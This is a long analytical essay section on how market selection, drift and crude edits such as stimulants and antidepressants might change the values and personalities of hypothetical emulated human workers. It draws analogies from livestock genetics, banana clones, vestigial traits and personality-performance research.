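A newer Holstein defect shows that two copies of a stretch of DNA can differ even when standard genetic tests show them as matching. These tests read markers spaced along a chromosome instead of every letter of the DNA. *New mutation within a common haplotype is associated with calf muscle weakness* (2024) traces the defect to a bull called Southwind, born in 1984. By those markers, he had two matching copies of a stretch of chromosome 16 that goes back at least to 1952, but only one copy contained a new mutation that leaves many calves too weak to stand.

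Of 46 heifers known to have inherited the mutation from both parents, 52% died before they were 18 months old, compared with 2.4% of heifers without it. The true death rate may be higher, since farmers may have tested mainly the healthier calves. Southwind was born 38 years before veterinarians first described the condition in 2022.

The mutation is also much more common in American Holsteins, at 4.8% of gene copies, than in Swiss ones, at 0.56% (Weber, Akyurek and colleagues, 2026, *First European case of recessive early-onset muscle weakness syndrome*). With random mating, about one American calf in 430 would inherit two copies, but only one Swiss calf in 32,000. The Swiss calf described in that paper was inbred, and its pedigree led back to two American bulls that carried the mutation.

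Even strains that scientists try hard to keep uniform have diverged. C57BL/6 mice are so inbred that any two should be almost as alike as identical twins. In 1951 the US National Institutes of Health started a colony with mice from the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, and the two colonies have bred separately since. Mice descended from the NIH colony now carry a mutation that damages the retina, while Jackson mice have lost part of a gene that helps control blood sugar. The protein-coding parts of the two colonies' genes have only a few dozen differences, and geneticists have linked one of them to the NIH mice's weaker response to cocaine.

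Nobody selected the NIH mice for their response to cocaine, so chance is the most likely explanation. Random copying errors would not cause such a divergence among emulations, but separate training could. If two firms license Carla in the same month and each retrains her for its own clients, a customer who has worked with one firm's Carla may misjudge the other's. Comparing the two files would reveal every difference within seconds, but not which differences mattered.

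### Bananas and a changed environment

Edible bananas rarely have seeds, so growers propagate them from pieces of existing plants, and the plants on a plantation are clones of one another. In the mid-twentieth century, most exported bananas were of the Gros Michel variety. A soil fungus, now called race 1 of Fusarium wilt, ruined the plantations. *Identifying bacterial and fungal communities* describes how exporters switched in the 1960s to Cavendish, a variety that resists it. Cavendish now makes up about half of the world's banana production and at least 95% of its international trade.

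Exporters chose Cavendish because it survived the disease, and as a side effect most of the bananas their customers ate changed. The disease drove Gros Michel out of most of the export trade but did not make it extinct. Munhoz, Vargas and colleagues (2024), in *Fusarium Tropical Race 4 in Latin America and the Caribbean*, report that local markets in the region still prefer Gros Michel and other susceptible varieties, and that farmers still grow them.

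After the switch, the big exporters also prematurely abandoned their research on the disease. Tropical Race 4, a strain that kills Cavendish, was first detected in Taiwan in the late 1960s, soon after exporters had changed over (Gutiérrez, 2026, *Chiquita sees banana breakthrough with breedable Cavendish*). The strain reached Africa in 2013 and South America in 2019. In July 2026, Ecuador confirmed a second case on land next to the farm where it had found the first (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*).

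Peter Stedman of the banana company Chiquita told Gutiérrez that the fungus is an existential threat, though it might take between a decade and a century to play out. Chiquita is developing a replacement banana, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. Munhoz and colleagues expect devastating local losses but think consumers are unlikely to see bananas disappear, because plenty of clean soil remains. The fungus spreads slowly, although its spores can survive in the ground for up to 30 years. So far, growers have tended to move the same clone elsewhere. *The Evolving Threat of Fusarium Wilt TR4* describes how Cavendish production expanded in the countries along the Mekong as the disease reduced it in southern China.

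Replacing Cavendish is harder than replacing Gros Michel was, because exporters have no equally good resistant variety ready to plant. *Banana breeding by genome design* explains that breeders must produce a sterile, seedless fruit from fertile parents. In November 2026 Chiquita announced a fertile version of Cavendish that it can cross with resistant bananas. Stedman says any successor must taste and look like Cavendish, because shoppers expect it.

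For emulations, the equivalent of the fungus might be a confidence trick. A swindler who finds a story that persuades one Carla can use it on a million others, and if he has stolen a copy of her, he can practise on it until the story works. Her employers could replace her in seconds, whereas a banana plantation takes months to bear fruit again. But they would need a substitute who wouldn't fall for the trick and whom customers would accept, and they would have to find one before the money was stolen.

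### Why some disused traits vanish and others stay

*The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* distinguishes relaxed selection, in which a once useful trait has become useless, from reversed selection, in which it has become harmful. According to the review, a trait should disappear much more readily under reversed selection.

Selection on singing reversed among crickets on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Males sing to attract females, but a non-native parasitic fly uses the song to find them, and its larvae eat them alive. Males with a mutation that flattens their wings can't sing, and within about 20 generations they went from rare or absent to roughly 90% of the males. These silent males still have the urge to sing and move their wings as if they were singing.

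An edit could have the same result in an emulation. A firm might stop a clerk from interrupting her colleagues by cutting the connection between her wish to talk and her voice, and leave her wanting to talk all day. Her output would be the same as if the wish had gone.

Insects and their relatives that no longer reproduce sexually offer a cleaner comparison, because both sexes stop needing their sexual traits at the same time. The review on vestigial behaviours reports that the females' traits seem to have declined more than the males'. Attracting or accepting a mate may waste effort for a female that reproduces alone, whereas males are so rare in these species that selection seldom acts on their behaviour. This suggests that disused traits decline faster when keeping them is more harmful. The evidence is stronger than a comparison between unrelated species would provide, but it can't rule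 out that the females' traits were easier for mutations to damage.

At least one population has lost its fear of predators very quickly. In 2003 Australian conservationists moved a few dozen northern quolls, small spotted marsupials, to an island without cats or dingoes. When biologists tested the island quolls thirteen generations later, the animals ignored the smell of both predators. Quolls from the mainland avoided it, and so did their captive-born young, which had never met a predator.

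Thirteen generations is far too short for random mutations to have destroyed the fear. If a single existing variant removed it, and half the founders' gene copies were already that variant, it would have needed an advantage of about 42% per generation to reach 99%, ignoring dominance. More plausibly, many genes each contributed a little and breeding brought the fearless versions together, as it did in Belyaev's foxes. The founders may also have been an unusually bold few dozen. Nobody can now tell how much of the change came from breeding and how much from bold founders, because the comparison included only one such island population, with one set of founders.

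Tammar wallabies on Kangaroo Island, off southern Australia, have kept much more of their caution. Rising seas cut the island off about 9,500 years ago, well over a thousand wallaby generations, and foxes have never lived there. The wallabies still become more watchful when they see a stuffed fox. One explanation is that eagles still hunt them, and a wallaby that watches for eagles can't easily be careless about everything else. If so, the reaction to foxes has no use of its own and has lasted because it is linked to watching for eagles.

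Something similar may protect genes. *Molecular evolution of anthocyanin pigmentation genes following losses of flower color* measured how fast pigment genes were changing in plants whose flowers had lost their pigment. To tell whether selection still protects a gene, biologists take the ratio of mutations that alter its protein to those that don't, adjusted for how many of each are possible. A ratio near one means that selection no longer protects the gene. In two of the genes, the ratio roughly doubled after the flowers lost their colour but stayed below one, so selection was still preserving them, presumably because the plants used them for something else.

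Emulated minds may have many values of this kind. A worker's affection for her family might look useless to an employer, but if the same disposition makes her loyal to her team, weakening it would reduce both. The wallabies and the flowers suggest that such a value could last a long time. That evidence is less reassuring if a developer can try a thousand edits and finds one that reduces her affection for her family but leaves her loyalty to the team intact.

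Blind cavefish show how hard it is to identify afterwards why a trait was lost. Mexican tetra that live in rivers have eyes, but many cave populations have almost none. Maintaining vision takes about 15% of a small young fish's resting energy and about 5% of a larger fish's, so a blind fish needs less food in a cave where food is scarce. If blindness gave an advantage of only 1% per generation, a variant that caused it could spread from one fish in 1,000 to half the population in about 700 generations, again ignoring dominance.

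But the fish have had much longer than that. One genetic estimate has them living in caves for less than 20,000 years, and another for more than 160,000 generations. On the longer estimate, even harmless mutations that broke the eyes at a rate of one in 100,000 per generation would have blinded most of the fish. There is also evidence for linkage, because a developmental signal that gives cavefish larger jaws and more taste buds also makes their eyes degenerate. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* notes growing evidence that selection can favour the loss of eyes in cavefish and of flight in birds, especially when a trait takes a lot of energy to maintain. This evidence doesn't show how much of the loss each cause explains.

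*Convergent reductive evolution in bee-associated lactic acid bacteria* points out that, without an experiment, it is hard to tell useful losses from accidental ones if they happened while a species was adapting to a new home. Biologists can't go back to the first fish that entered a cave and watch them evolve again. A firm with an archive could rerun a clan from before an edit to see whether the change had been profitable, although it would have little reason to if the edited clan was already making money.

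## Studies of how workers' values and personality relate to output

The more strongly a value correlates with output, the further selection for output would move it. If employers chose the 1,000 most productive people in the world, the formula for a correlated response implies that each 0.1 of correlation would move the average for that value among the people chosen by about half a standard deviation.

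Psychologists have measured such correlations among ordinary employees for decades, mostly to help firms decide whom to hire. They have studied personality far more than values. Most of this research uses the "Big Five" traits, which are conscientiousness (being organized, persistent and dutiful), extraversion, agreeableness (being cooperative and considerate), emotional stability, and openness to experience.

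### Personality and job performance

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined three large reviews of personality and job performance. It estimated that performance correlates at 0.19 with conscientiousness, 0.10 with extraversion, 0.10 with agreeableness, 0.09 with emotional stability and 0.05 with openness. A follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), raised the estimate for conscientiousness to 0.21 and two of the others by 0.01. *Big five personality traits and performance*, which draws on more than 50 meta-analyses, gives 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.14 for extraversion and −0.15 for neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability.

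These relationships are weak. With a correlation of 0.2, about 58% of workers who are one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness perform better than the average worker.

The observed correlations were weaker still. In the oldest of the three reviews, the one for conscientiousness was 0.12. Most studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Random error in the ratings makes the observed correlation weaker than the real one. To correct for this, Sackett and colleagues divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which they assume is 0.60. This raises 0.12 to 0.15.

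Many earlier reviews made a second correction. If a firm hires only the top half of applicants on a test, its workers' scores vary less than the applicants' did, so the correlation among workers is lower than it would be among all applicants. The right adjustment in that case would multiply the workers' correlation by 1.67. But in about 80% of studies, the researchers tested people who already had the job and had usually been hired on some other basis. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the adjustment for such studies should usually be below 10%, and they made no adjustment where they lacked the data to do it properly.

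Oh, Le and Roth dispute this, arguing that hiring can narrow the range of scores substantially in these studies too. Sackett and colleagues reply that this could happen if a firm had hired the top tenth of applicants by a method that correlates above 0.70 with the test, but that such cases must be rare. The dispute matters most for intelligence tests. Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimated correlation between these tests and performance from 0.51 to 0.31, and a newer analysis of studies from this century puts it at 0.23. Sackett and colleagues' estimate for conscientiousness fell from 0.31 to 0.19, mainly because newer reviews had found weaker correlations.

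Both sides want to know how well a test works among job applicants, but employers of emulations could choose from all of humanity. Very careless people may never finish their training or apply, and if so, conscientiousness would correlate more strongly with productivity across humanity than among applicants. Errors in the personality test also lower the measured correlation. Sackett and colleagues don't correct for these errors because a hiring firm has to use the test as it is, but selection for output would act on the trait itself. If the test has a reliability of 0.80, correcting for its errors raises a correlation of 0.19 to 0.21.

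Omitting unpublished results, by contrast, raises the estimate. Kepes and McDaniel (2015), in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, reanalysed the largest collection of such data and concluded that the correlation between conscientiousness and job performance was about 0.06 too high, mainly because small effects were missing from the journals.

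Applicants also have a reason to lie. *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection* (Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm, 2022) cites studies in which 30–50% of applicants faked their answers. It found a raw correlation between conscientiousness and performance of 0.14 among applicants and 0.18 among existing employees, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 12% of the studies had tested real applicants and measured their performance later. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, found a larger gap for personality tests in general. In matched studies, the correlation was 0.27 when little depended on the answers and 0.12 when a job depended on them.

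When people fake their answers, a personality test predicts their performance less well, but the trait itself is just as closely related to performance. A firm that copied its most productive workers wouldn't need to test their personalities, so the correlations from honest answers are the better guide to how far selection would shift a trait.

### Different jobs favour different people

An average over all jobs can hide strong selection within some of them. *Occupational characteristics moderate personality–performance relations in major occupational groups* covers 89,639 workers in nine occupational groups. More conscientious workers tended to perform better in all nine. According to the University of Arkansas' *Personality Traits Predict Performance Differently Across Different Jobs*, agreeableness mattered more in healthcare than elsewhere, as did extraversion in sales and management.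 Market selection might therefore favor more agreeable clans in nursing but not in drafting.

Personality predicted performance best in moderately complex jobs. If it affects performance less in the most complex jobs, selection for output would change the personalities of surgeons and senior lawyers less than the averages across jobs suggest.

Investors choosing templates early could probably guess which traits to look for. In 77% of the occupational groups, the two traits that occupational experts rated most relevant were also the two that best predicted performance.

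Agreeableness is the Big Five trait closest to the docility that Caplan expects employers to want. If its correlation with productivity were 0.10, the 1,000 most productive people would be about half a standard deviation more agreeable than average, but roughly 300 of them would be less agreeable than average. Employers who wanted humble workaholics would therefore have to look for them deliberately.

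### What workers care about

Personality is a poor substitute for values, because a conscientious woman may work hard for her church, her children or a bigger house. *Personality traits and personal values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found consistent but generally not large relationships between the Big Five and the values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used list. Suppose a value has a correlation of 0.3 with conscientiousness, which has a correlation of 0.2 with output. If the value is otherwise unrelated to output, its correlation with output is only 0.06.

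The most useful direct evidence comes from *Are We All the Same?* (Chheda, 2026), which analyses data on 4,710 employees of 34 companies. The employees had completed a questionnaire about ten values, most of them similar to Schwartz's. The measure of job performance covered results, teamwork, communication, effort and compliance with rules.

The strongest correlation between any of the ten values and performance was −0.06, for "science", an interest in knowledge, research and data. The correlation was 0.03 for the desire for power and success, 0.02 for tradition, −0.01 for the love of pleasure, and zero to two decimal places for altruism. All ten values together explained about 1% of the differences in performance, so even the best combination of them had a correlation of about 0.11 with performance.

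If these figures hold for emulations, selection for output would leave altruists about as common as they are among humans. Correcting for errors in ratings as Sackett and colleagues do would raise the strongest correlation only from 0.06 to 0.08.

But the average could be near zero because a value helps in some jobs and hurts in others. Ismail, Karkoulian and Kertechian (2019, *Which personal values matter most?*) found that different values went with better outcomes in different jobs. Altruism might help a nurse and hinder a debt collector. Selection could then push the values of two clans in opposite directions while the average stayed the same.

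Chheda also reports much higher correlations from a second group, 426 workers recruited online: 0.30 for power, 0.23 for altruism and 0.11 for tradition. These workers probably rated their own performance, so some of them may have described themselves favourably on both questionnaires. I put more weight on the larger sample.

Across 77 samples from five decades of research, the average correlation between work values and performance is about 0.26. That average includes studies of how well a worker's values match the firm's. A match may improve performance whatever the firm's values are, so the correlation doesn't imply that selection would move the whole population's values in one direction.

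Interest in the work also correlates with performance. Sackett and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.24 between performance and how well a person's interests match her job. The clan that performs best at a job, such as surgery or accounting, would then probably like that work more than most people who do it. This is stronger support for Hanson's picture of workers who love their jobs than anything in the personality data, but it is little evidence of what else they would love.

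Integrity tests, which firms use to screen out dishonest applicants, have a comparatively strong link with performance among measures related to moral character. Sackett and colleagues give a correlation of 0.31, but this is the average of two reviews that found 0.44 and 0.18, and nobody has explained why they differ. Pletzer and Abrahams (2025) report in *Personality and job performance* that personality in general predicts harmful behaviour at work better than it predicts how well people do their tasks. Selection would therefore favour honest clans more if employers counted what a worker steals or spoils as well as what she produces.

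There is much less evidence on religion and on work centrality, which is the importance of work relative to the rest of a person's life. The value closest to religion in Chheda's data is tradition, which includes dedication to ritual. Its correlation of 0.02 gives little support to Hanson's forecast that emulations will be more religious. But many people value old customs without believing in a god, so a direct measure of religion might give a different result.

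Earnings are hard to use as a measure of output here, because values also affect which job a person chooses. A man who cares about money may become a banker, while his equally able sister becomes a nurse. His higher pay doesn't show that caring about money makes anyone better at either job.

### People of exceptional ability

Templates would come from far above the ordinary range, so studies of exceptional people might be a better guide. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports on 1,037 men and 613 women who had scored in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at 13. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organizations. These proportions are far higher than in the general population, but more than 90% of the group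 held none of these positions.

The men and women also had different priorities. ETH WPF's *Life Paths of Math Fe/male Talents* summarizes the results as showing that the men were willing to put more time into their careers, while the women gave more time to family and community. All of them had been in the top 1% as children. So people of great ability can have quite different priorities, and an employer who needed only ability could find it in people with either set.

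According to the same summary, reaching a leading position or making a major advance takes a great deal of time and intense commitment. If employers chose templates from among famous scientists and chief executives, they would therefore mostly get people who had accepted long hours, even if hours had no connection with ability.

For short tasks, devotion to work may give an emulation less of an advantage than it gives a human. A human who works 70 hours a week can outproduce an equally skilled colleague who works 40, but a firm could start a rested copy of either for each short task. Sackett and colleagues distinguish typical performance over a long period from maximum performance, such as when a soldier repairs a radio while an observer watches. Effort varies less between people in maximum performance, so ability should matter more. A rested copy that works for an hour is closer to maximum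 performance.

Even the most selective of these studies followed people far less productive than those who would become templates. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006) followed 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% on ability tests before they were 13. If ability is normally distributed, such people average about four standard deviations above the mean. But they were chosen for test scores rather than output, and with a correlation of 0.31 between ability and performance, they would average only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in performance, compared with 5.3 for the thousand most productive people. The true figure for the group is probably higher, because the 0.31 comes from comparing people within jobs, and many people could never get the jobs these 380 can do.

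### Too much of a good trait

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012) examines cases in which more of a personality trait stops improving performance, or harms it, beyond a certain point.

For example, suppose conscientiousness adds 0.2c − 0.05c² to a worker's output, where c is her conscientiousness in standard deviations above the mean and output is also in standard deviations. The contribution is largest at c = 2, and by c = 4 it has fallen back to zero, the same as for someone of average conscientiousness. An ordinary sample would still show a correlation of 0.2 between conscientiousness and output. From that correlation, the usual formula gives an average c of 1.1 for the thousand most productive people, but with this curve their average is about 0.7. They also vary less in conscientiousness than the formula predicts, because selection removes people with very high conscientiousness as well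 as those with low conscientiousness.

The effect of conscientiousness may also depend on ability. Harris-Watson, Kung and colleagues, in *The Interaction between Conscientiousness and General Mental Ability*, tested this in four samples totalling 2,922 employees. In three of the samples, conscientiousness made up for low or moderate ability, but among very able people, high conscientiousness was unimportant for task performance or even harmed it. For example, checking everything twice reduces a less able clerk's mistakes but may only slow down a very able one.

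If this holds for the ablest people on Earth, templates might be hardly more conscientious than average. But other research found no such interaction, and the "high-ability" employees in a sample are still ordinary compared with the ablest person in eight million.

A weak correlation between a trait and success among elite workers doesn't prove that the trait had no effect on who joined the elite. Harris-Watson and colleagues describe an argument that people can get into a select group through either ability or hard work, so members who have less of one tend to have more of the other. Suppose half the partners in a law firm are brilliant and lazy, and the other half are less gifted but tireless. Hard work would seem unrelated to success among the partners, even though many of them would never have become partners without it.

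### How long a template's character would last

The shift at scanning lasts among working copies only if their experience doesn't undo it. In 2000 the psychologists Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 studies that had tested the same people's personalities more than once. Over about seven years, earlier and later scores correlated at 0.54 for people of college age and 0.74 for people between 50 and 70. Emulations would do most of their work at the older of these ages, when personality changes more slowly.

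Test error accounts for part of the gap between 0.74 and 1. With a test reliability of 0.80, the underlying correlation would be about 0.93. If the changes in each seven-year period were independent, the correlation with the starting level would fall to about 0.8 after 20 years and 0.3 after a subjective century. If a clan started 1.1 standard deviations above the human mean in conscientiousness, its veterans would average only about 0.3 above the mean after that century, while new copies from the original scan would still start at 1.1. The real loss would probably be smaller, since some of a person's temperament seems to last for life.

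Correlations over time also don't measure changes that everyone shares. If a century of office work made every clan less adventurous by the same amount, the differences between clans would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect.

Watrin and colleagues cite evidence that starting a first job or taking on a new role changes personality. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* treats openness as a trait that helps people move into managerial and professional jobs and that changes as a result. A firm that copied an emulation after promoting it would also copy any such change.

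Few studies have followed personality and work together for long. *Transactions between Big-5 personality traits and job characteristics across 20 years* (Holman and Hughes, 2021) is one exception, but it covers only a fifth of a subjective century. Researchers have generally followed values for shorter periods than personality. No study can show whether a person who loves music at 50 would still love it after another 100 years in the same job.

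### How far each value might move

The table applies the formula to the 1,000 most productive humans and gives the shifts in standard deviations. For personality, integrity and interests, the ranges cover the middle 80% of work settings, based on Sackett and colleagues' estimates of how much correlations vary between studies. For the other values, the main figure comes from Chheda's large sample and is corrected for errors in ratings. The range extends to the uncorrected figure from the online sample.

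| Trait or value | Correlation with output | Shift | Range of correlations | Range of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity test score | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.05 to 0.57 | 0.3 to 3.0 |
| Interest in the job | 0.24 | 1.3 | −0.08 to 0.56 | −0.4 to 3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 1.1 | 0.02 to 0.40 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.6 | −0.06 to 0.28 | −0.3 to 1.5 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 0.5 | −0.08 to 0.28 | −0.4 to 1.5 |
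| Emotional stability | 0.09 | 0.5 | −0.01 to 0.19 | −0.1 to 1.0 |
| Openness | 0.06 | 0.3 | −0.03 to 0.15 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Desire for power and success | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.30 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Tradition | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Altruism | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 to 0.23 | 0.0 to 1.2 |
| Interest in science | −0.08 | −0.4 | −0.08 to 0.11 | −0.4 to 0.6 |

Employers who had to rely on hiring methods would get smaller shifts at first. The best single method that Sackett and colleagues examined, an interview with set questions, correlates at 0.42 with performance. If employers chose 1,000 people by such interviews alone, and the interviews detected conscientiousness only through its effect on performance, conscientiousness would shift by about 0.5 instead of 1.1.

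The main estimates for altruism, tradition and the desire for power are all smaller than the shift that luck would typically cause in a group of ten templates, so the group's views on these matters would depend mostly on who happened to be in it.

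## Drugs, brain injury and stimulation as evidence about crude edits

Exact copying adds no variety once employers have chosen their templates, so any disposition that no template has must come from experience or from an edit. Nobody has edited an emulation, but doctors have changed millions of brains with drugs, surgery and electrodes, often while only partly understanding how the treatment works. The effects on their patients are the best available evidence on whether a crude edit could change what people want without making them worse at their work.

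### Why Hanson expects only crude edits

Hanson compares the brain to a badly tangled old program that survives only as object code. Programmers write source code with meaningful names and explanatory notes, which are lost when another program translates it into object code, the instructions the machine runs. Someone who has only the object code can run it, copy it, or change an instruction at random and see what happens. But she can't easily remove, say, the part that calculates interest, because she doesn't know where it is or what else relies on it.

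Hanson suggested in 1994 that the brain is so tangled because evolution mostly left old systems alone and wrapped new ones around them. If so, a clerk's wish for her colleagues' approval might depend on much older systems that also control her attention and sleep, and an engineer who weakened the wish might disturb those too.

Hanson's correspondent Smigrodzki objected that brains organize themselves, with a few general principles acting on experience to produce most of the detail in an adult brain. An engineer would then need to understand only those principles. Hanson answered that plenty of old software also learns from data, and its object code is no easier to read. He added that nobody knows whether the principles are few, or whether different parts of the brain use the same "language". Programmers try to tidy up ageing software, but he said this is very hard and has had limited success.

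Even if Smigrodzki is right about the principles, they might not help much with values. An engineer could know exactly how brains learn without knowing where a particular accountant's brain stores her devotion to her church.

Other writers expect emulations to be easy to change. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* argues that people could easily change and improve them on any defined measure of performance. Koene (2011) points out that an emulation gives access to every operation underlying a mind, so researchers could try gradual, tentative changes. Both views fit Hanson's comparison, because people can try things out without understanding them. In *Book Review*, Alexander compares the editors of emulations to people who don't know HTML, the language of web pages, but can usually work out how to change a page's background colour.

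Brains also tolerate damage better than most software does. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and most of these children can still walk and talk. Hanson suspects that human brains have a lot of spare capacity, and that for many jobs a developer might discard 50% to 90% of an emulation's mental modules before its work suffered. That would save a great deal of money when wages are close to the cost of hardware. But it is in tension with his forecast that emulations would stay recognizably human, since removing those modules might also remove most of what the worker cared about outside her job.

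### How often a blind change helps

Around 1930 Fisher, the geneticist behind the fundamental theorem, worked out how often a random change should be an improvement. Picture a worker as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait that affects her work. The ideal worker for the job is another point, at a distance d. An edit moves her a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if she ends up closer to the ideal. If θ is the angle between the direction of the edit and the direction of the ideal, then

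new distance² = d² + r² − 2 × d × r × cos θ

She is closer than before only if cos θ is greater than r/(2d). When many traits matter, most directions are almost at right angles to the ideal, so cos θ is usually close to zero. With n traits it roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. This gives

chance that an edit helps = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. With 100 traits and a distance of 1, edits of size 0.02 help about 46% of the time, those of size 0.1 about 31% of the time, and those of size 0.5 only about 0.6% of the time. A tiny edit is almost as likely to help as to harm. A large one usually overshoots or disturbs too many other traits.

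The odds that an edit helps also depend on how good the worker already is. For an edit of size 0.1, they fall from 31% to 16% if she starts half as far from the ideal, and rise to 40% if she starts twice as far away. The best lawyer is presumably close to the ideal for legal work, so most changes would make her worse at it. But she may be far from the ideal for living without a body among a million copies of herself, since humans did not evolve in those conditions. Edits that help with that may be easier to find.

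Real edits wouldn't change all of a worker's traits in random directions. A drug that acts on one type of receptor might affect only ten traits that matter for the job, and an edit of size 0.5 would then help about a fifth of the time. The chance that an edit helps therefore depends heavily on how many traits it affects, and nobody knows that number for a typical edit.

### Testing edits on disposable copies

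A firm with an emulation can try a different edit on each of 1,000 copies, keep the six or so that improve, and delete the others, as Shulman pointed out. A doctor whose treatment helped 0.6% of patients and harmed the rest would soon have to stop. The table shows how much closer the best of 1,000 random edits would bring the worker to the ideal, if the worker has 100 traits and starts at a distance of 1 from it.

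| Size of edit | Share that help | Helpful edits in 1,000 | Distance removed by the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46% | about 460 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 31% | about 310 | about 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | about 6 | 3–4% |

With enough copies, large edits produce the best single result, even though they almost always fail. Copying therefore removes the main reason to be careful, at least for a firm that doesn't mind what happens to the failed copies.

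Even the best large edit in the table moves the worker about 0.16 towards the ideal and about 0.47 in other directions, so most of the change has nothing to do with the reason the firm chose it. The model also counts only traits that affect output. If the same edit altered her feelings about her sister, the test wouldn't detect it.

Testing single edits is cheap. If a firm needs about 14,000 hour-long tasks to detect a 1% difference in output, and an hour of hardware costs $1, then testing one edit costs about $14,000 and testing 1,000 costs about $14 million. If none of the 1,000 edits affected output and the firm accepted a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, about 50 would still look like improvements, and each might change the worker's values without raising output. Retesting those 50 would cost $700,000 and eliminate nearly all of them.

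Combinations are a bigger problem. A thousand edits make 499,500 pairs, which would cost about $7 billion to test in the same way, and 166 million sets of three. If any two edits have a 1% chance of clashing badly, the chance that a random set contains no clashing pair is 64% for ten edits, 15% for 20 and practically zero for 50. A developer who had tested every pair could always find a set of at least 90 edits with no clashing pairs, but she would still not know about clashes that occur only when three edits are combined.

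Edits can also interfere with each other without directly conflicting. If several large edits each do as well alone as the best one in the table, and their side effects are unrelated, two together bring the worker slightly closer to the ideal than one does. A third undoes part of the gain, and a fourth leaves her worse than she was before any edits, because the side effects accumulate faster than the benefits. If the edits are equally well aimed but a fifth of that size, the gains continue until about the 27th. So a thousand crude edits are unlikely to produce a thousand improvements in the same mind. Hanson seems to expect something similar. In his scenario, the list of possible edits grows slowly after an early burst of discovery, but perhaps without adding much value.

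A firm could make further progress by testing another thousand changes on its best edited copy. If it chose the most effective size of edit each time, it could halve the distance to the ideal in about 13 such rounds. The resulting copy would be closer to the ideal than the best unedited template.

Hanson suggested in 1994 that ordinary human variety might make edits unnecessary, partly because copies would find ways to be different. He cited identical twins, who he says differ much more when they grow up together than when they grow up apart, and expected a member of a million-copy family to try even harder to be unlike the rest. That might give each copy its own hobbies and opinions, but it wouldn't give a firm a more productive template than the one it had.

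### Stimulants and the quality of effort

Stimulants are the edit Alexander most expects employers to use. In 2020 the psychologist Carl Roberts and his colleagues pooled 47 placebo-controlled trials of single doses in healthy adults. Methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, improved scores on cognitive tests by 0.21 standard deviations overall, with gains of about 0.4 in recall and sustained attention. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe to keep people with narcolepsy awake, improved scores by 0.12. The trials of dextroamphetamine showed no effect.

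A gain of 0.21 standard deviations would move an average person to about the 58th percentile. Small differences like this matter when one clan can take all the work. Hanson's estimates for the best workers imply that each standard deviation adds roughly a quarter to output, so an extra 0.21 would add about 5%. That is more than the 3% by which he expects the best clan to lead the second best, so every clan would have to use the edit or lose its business to one that did.

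That calculation assumes that test scores carry over to real work, and the evidence for this is poor. In a study published in 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and her colleagues gave 40 healthy young adults methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo on different days, without telling them which was which. The volunteers worked on the knapsack problem, in which a person has to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. On the drugs, they spent longer and tried more moves, but their choices were more random and their final knapsacks were worth less on average. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs, which is a bad sign for firms that would be giving these drugs to the world's most able people.

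A German trial with 39 male chess players had similar results. The players took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo and played 3,059 fifteen-minute games against a computer. With each of the three drugs they thought longer and lost more games by running out of time, so their overall results didn't improve. When the researchers left out the games lost on time, the players scored higher with modafinil and methylphenidate than with the placebo.

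An employer of emulations could give such a worker more time, since she can run it faster at the same cost per subjective hour. The chess result is therefore more encouraging for her than the knapsack result, in which people used more time and still did worse. Perhaps stimulants help with work that benefits from patience and harm work that requires a search for a new approach. If so, market selection would spread stimulants among copies that check contracts but not among those that design buildings.

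These trials mostly measured the effects of a single dose, so they can't show what a stimulant would do over a subjective century. A firm could, however, avoid some long-term effects by restarting workers from an earlier state. The trials also didn't find that the volunteers lost interest in everything except the task, the effect on values that Alexander predicts.

### Antidepressants, desire and concern for others

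Alexander's claim that existing drugs can suppress sexual desire has much stronger support. A 2009 meta-analysis by Alessandro Serretti and Alberto Chiesa found that about 26% to 80% of people on the antidepressants with the clearest effects had some sexual problem, compared with 14% on a placebo. These problems included loss of desire and difficulty with arousal or orgasm. Most people in these studies were depressed, and depression also reduces desire, but this can't explain the difference from the placebo.

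An edit meant to change one trait may also change others. In a 2023 trial, Christelle Langley and her colleagues gave 66 healthy volunteers either the antidepressant escitalopram or a placebo for at least three weeks. The drug had no detectable effect on tests of attention and memory, though more people taking it reported trouble reaching orgasm. It also made people less responsive to rewards and penalties when they had to learn by trial and error which choice was better. That might harm the work of a trader who has to notice that last year's strategy has stopped working, but not that of a clerk whose duties never change.

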